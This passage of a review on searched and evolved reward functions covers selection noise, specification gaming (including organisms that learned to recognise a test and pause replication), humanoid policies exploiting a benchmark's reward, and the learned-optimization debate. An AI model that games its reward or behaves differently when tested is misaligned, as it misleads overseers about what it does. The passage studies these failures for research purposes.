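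In a real search, some rewards are better than others. If their true fitness varies with standard deviation $\tau$ and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected real advantage of the winner is only a fraction of its apparent one:

$$\text{real advantage}=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\times\text{apparent advantage}$$

If both standard deviations are 10, the best of 100 rewards scores about 95 on average, and its true fitness is about 78. That is well above the average of 60, but half of the reward's apparent lead is due to luck.

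Retesting only the winner on new seeds corrects its score but doesn't improve the choice. Retesting the ten best and choosing again improves the choice, but the new winner's score is also too high because it is the best of ten. An unbiased final score therefore requires a third set of seeds. Metoyer's search used all three sets. It tried 120 rewards proposed by the evolution strategy CMA-ES and 120 drawn at random, and trained agents with each on two gridworld tasks. The table shows the success rate, averaged over all of training, for the reward finally chosen from each group.

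| Source of the reward | Search, 3 seeds per task | Choice among the top three, 10 seeds | Final test, 20 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES | 0.692 | 0.596 | 0.593 |
| Random draws | 0.610 | 0.632 | 0.581 |

CMA-ES lost its search lead on fresh seeds, and the two rewards did about equally well on these tasks in the final test. Luck can't fully explain this, because it would have lowered all six finalists' scores, but the scores of the three from the random draws rose. Metoyer suggests that some sets of seeds may have been easier than others.

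A whole search can also succeed by luck. In *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, Cardenoso and Caarls ran Eureka and their own method ten times on each of five robot tasks. Every training run within a search used the same seed. They then trained new agents on each final reward, using that seed and four others. Averaged over the ten searches, the final rewards from both methods did worse than the simulator's original reward on every task. The best of ten beat the original on several tasks, but Cardenoso and Caarls selected it using the same four-seed average they report, so its score is probably too high. They used a small language model, GPT-4.1 nano, so a stronger one might do better on average.

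Cardenoso and Caarls point out that luck matters less to someone who only wants a good policy. A good policy can be kept even if it came from a lucky training run. Luck becomes a problem when someone trains another agent on the same reward and expects the same result.

### When the fitness measure is wrong

More seeds don't help if the fitness measure has a loophole. Google DeepMind (2020) calls it "specification gaming" when behaviour exploits such a loophole at the expense of the intended outcome, and attributes it to a badly specified task rather than a flaw in the learning algorithm. Specification gaming can happen in either loop of a two-loop search. If agents exploit the reward but the fitness measure is sound, their fitness is low and the outer loop discards the reward. If the fitness measure is flawed, the outer loop keeps rewards from which agents learn to exploit the flaw, and a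 more thorough search finds more of these rewards.

Lehman, Clune, Misevic and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, collected cases like these from researchers who work with simulated evolution:

| What the experimenters measured | What evolved |
|---|---|
| How fast a simulated creature moved | Tall, stiff bodies that fell over |
| How high a jumping creature's centre of gravity rose | Tall towers that didn't jump |
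| Whether a repaired program's output was in sorted order | A program that returned an empty list |
| Correct choices between edible and poisonous mushrooms | Networks that relied on the two kinds alternating |

Closing one loophole can open another. The biologist Charles Ofria wanted to stop mutations from making his digital organisms copy themselves faster, so he tested each mutant separately and removed the faster ones. The organisms evolved to recognise the test's inputs and stop copying themselves when they received those inputs.

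In all five cases, evolution changed bodies, networks or programs directly, and no learner was trained on an evolved reward. The cases show how selection can exploit a flawed fitness measure, but not how often the exploit would still appear if evolution changed the reward and a learner was trained on it.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), by researchers at Anthropic, its fellows programme and the University of Edinburgh, provides some evidence about that step. It compares six published methods, including Eureka and REvolve, in which language models write and revise rewards. On HumanoidBench, a set of tasks for a simulated humanoid, most of these methods select rewards by the trained policy's score under the benchmark's own reward, which is hidden from the language model. That reward gives credit for posture, speed and low effort.

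Two of the researchers watched 257 clips of trained policies from four benchmarks without knowing which method had produced each one. On HumanoidBench, 9 of the 67 policies reached at least 75 per cent of the score that counts as success, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. The humanoids flailed instead of walking or crawling. The researchers then wrote two policies by hand, one hopping backwards and one rocking in place, and got similar scores, which confirms that the loophole is in the fitness measure. But the raters saw only policies from searched rewards, so it isn't clear whether training directly on the benchmark's reward would have produced anything better.

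Another policy, which had to scratch a patient's itch, scored well on the benchmark's reward but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with over 3,000 newtons, about the weight of 300 kilograms. It scored poorly on a second measure meant to capture human preferences. Scoring finished policies on a measure the search did not use is therefore a useful check that takes little extra work.

Replacing the formula with a judge creates other problems. One of the six methods has a language model rate video frames, but video doesn't show contact force. Human raters' scores correlated with the benchmark's at 0.78 on simple manipulation tasks but only 0.36 on patient-care tasks. The model's ratings were also least accurate for the best policies, where they differed from the benchmark score by about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1. Selection therefore gets weaker as the policies improve. The researchers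 recommend giving the judge any measurements the video doesn't show.

A more direct check is to ask a person which behaviours are better and calculate how often the reward ranks them the same way. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a metric of this kind and warns that it will be misleading if the person's answers don't reflect what they want.

### Parts of a reward that selection never tested

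A reward function assigns a number to every situation, but fitness depends only on what the agents did. If two rewards agree in every situation that the agents reach while learning, the agents will behave identically, and selection can't distinguish between the rewards, however much they differ elsewhere. The untested values depend on chance or on the form the experimenter chose for the reward. They start to matter when the world changes or when a better learner reaches situations that earlier ones never did.

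Abrantes and colleagues point out that agents in an evolving population change the world they live in. Selection continues, though, and can still correct the reward, as it did when useless coins flooded Bailey's simulation. If a reward is taken from a finished search, selection can no longer correct it.

Metoyer tested this with agents that have to find keys, open doors and pick up objects. The search rewards are modelled on bodily needs. There are four needs, each linked to an event: seeing something new, picking up an object, dropping one, and opening or closing a door. Each need has a level $h_k$ between 0 and 1 that starts at 0.5. The event lowers it, and it may rise again over time. The agent receives the task reward plus the fall in

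$$V(h)=\sum_k w_k h_k^2$$

from one step to the next. The search set a weight $w_k$, the amount of relief and the rate of return for each need, 12 numbers in all. In the reward that CMA-ES found, only the need for new views returns, so the agent gets paid for the first pickup, the first drop and the first door of each episode, but not for later ones.

Metoyer then trained new agents on a task the search had never used, a corridor with several closed doors, one of them locked. The table shows average success over training, with 20 agents per entry. The last row shows results for a hand-designed reward based on similar needs.

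| Reward | Door and key (searched) | Unlock and pick up (searched) | Corridor (new) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward | 0.286 | 0.003 | 0.004 |
| Task reward and novelty bonus | 0.603 | 0.006 | 0.064 |
| Best random draw | 0.867 | 0.294 | 0.298 |
| CMA-ES | 0.837 | 0.349 | 0.457 |
| Designed by hand | 0.903 | 0.073 | 0.768 |

The searched rewards clearly helped on the new task, so the search found something of general use. But only 4 of the 20 agents with the CMA-ES reward solved the corridor reliably, compared with all 20 that used the hand-designed one. In the corridor, the hand-designed reward also gives a bonus for exploring, but it counts only key pickups and the locked door. Metoyer suggests that the searched reward gives its bonus for the first door of any kind, so none is left when the agent reaches the locked door. A single bonus was enough in the two original tasks.

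In the second test, Metoyer added an action, absent from the search, that sets all four needs to zero. Taking it gives the agent all of $V$ at once, which at the start of an episode is $0.25\times(0.554+0.632+0.966+0.406)=0.64$. With this action available, the average success of new agents on the door-and-key task fell from 0.829 to 0.136, and only 4 of 20 agents solved the task, down from all 20. They did worse than agents with the task reward alone.

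By the end of training, these agents used the reset on 7.9 per cent of steps, less than the 14.3 per cent expected from choosing among the seven actions at random, so they hadn't become fixated on it. The formula suggests a different cause. After one reset, the needs for pickups, drops and doors stay at zero, so those events earn no reward for the rest of the episode and no longer guide the agent towards the key. Losing that guidance doesn't explain why these agents did worse than those with only the task reward, but the early rewards for resetting may have distracted them.

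This is the most direct recent test of an evolved reward outside the conditions of its search, but it covers only one learner, one new task and one exploit. Metoyer recommends including foreseeable exploits in the search but didn't test whether that would produce a reward that withstands them. Results also varied in *RLDISCOVER* (2026), which evolves learning algorithms instead of rewards. Its programs improved on the baseline in two to seven of eight other tasks, depending on where they had evolved.

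None of these experiments tests an unchanged searched reward on a stronger learner. The closest evidence concerns rewards that people wrote. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, found that more capable agents often earned more of a flawed reward while doing worse at the real task, sometimes after a sudden change in behaviour. Chiang and colleagues' navigation reward might fail this way, since a robot could earn more by waiting near the goal than by reaching it. A stronger learner can also make the choice of reward less important. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* used a modest learner for the manipulation tasks because a better one solves several of them with almost any reasonable reward.

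Two remedies for hand-written rewards could also help with searched ones. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats a reward as evidence of what its designer wanted in the settings the designer had in mind. If those settings contained only grass and dirt, the reward provides no evidence about lava, and the agent should be cautious around it. An outer loop could do something similar by keeping many rewards with equal fitness and treating a situation as unknown when they disagree about it. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) looks for environments that expose a reward's mistakes. In its driving simulations, an almost empty road with two other cars led to a crash, and its method worked better than choosing environments by how difficult they looked.

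### What human motives imply for trained AI

Natural selection favoured people who left descendants, but people want food, comfort and company, and many use contraception. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) uses this as an example of a general risk. A system selected for its behaviour may turn out to pursue a goal of its own, and training ensures only that this goal led to good behaviour during training. Many goals would do that, and training may favour one that is simple and quick to act on. Pain, for example, warns a child faster than working out what a stubbed toe means for its future descendants. In a new situation, the system could skilfully pursue the wrong goal.

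In his 2021 reply, *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (artificial general intelligence), Steven Byrnes argues that the comparison matches up the wrong processes. The genome specifies a learning algorithm and its rewards, so it corresponds to the code that developers write, while a brain's learning during life corresponds to training. Evolution therefore corresponds to the developers' work, and they can design a learning algorithm with far less computation than a blind search that has to train a complete agent for every attempt. Byrnes doesn't conclude that trained systems are safe, since what a learner comes to want can still differ from its reward.

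In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), Quintin Pope disputes the use of human evolution as evidence that an AI's abilities could suddenly extend to new situations while its good behaviour doesn't. In his view, a modern child is a new learner trained on different data, who grows up with ice cream, finds it rewarding and learns to like it. Nobody trained a human in the ancestral world and then moved that person to the modern one, so the child is not an example of a trained system whose goal failed in a new place. Pope also argues that human abilities grew so quickly because culture began to preserve what individuals had learned, which had previously died with them, and that AI training has no such bottleneck because the network keeps what it learns.

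The experiments with two loops support one premise of Hubinger and colleagues, that selection for an outcome can favour an agent with a different goal. This isn't always a failure of the search. Singh and colleagues tested nearly every reward on their lists and found that limited learners did best with rewards for things other than fitness. But the experimenters built the two loops and made the reward a separate component, so the results don't show that training a single network would produce a goal inside it. Hubinger and colleagues' argument depends most on that step.

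Byrnes's account fits these experiments well, because a searched reward corresponds to the developers' code. One of his premises has become weaker since 2021, because programs now search over rewards for training language models, as in Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning, and over learning algorithms, as in *RLDISCOVER*. Unlike evolution from scratch, these searches are feasible because a language model proposes sensible candidates and people still design most of the system. However, the failures of an outer loop can now enter AI training directly, through the reward.

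Pope's premise that learning is lost between generations holds for Darwinian searches, but not for population-based training, in which the copies keep the parent's network. His description of the modern child closely fits Metoyer's second test, because the agents that failed were new learners that had the reset from the start. The test therefore shows the risk of reusing a reward in a new environment, but gives no evidence about agents that have already learned the task. Studying those would require training agents without the reset and then switching it on. In Metoyer's ordinary condition, the button was present but did nothing, and by the end of training the agents pressed it on only 0.004 per cent of steps. This hints that if they stopped learning at that point, they would probably keep fetching the key after the reset was switched on.
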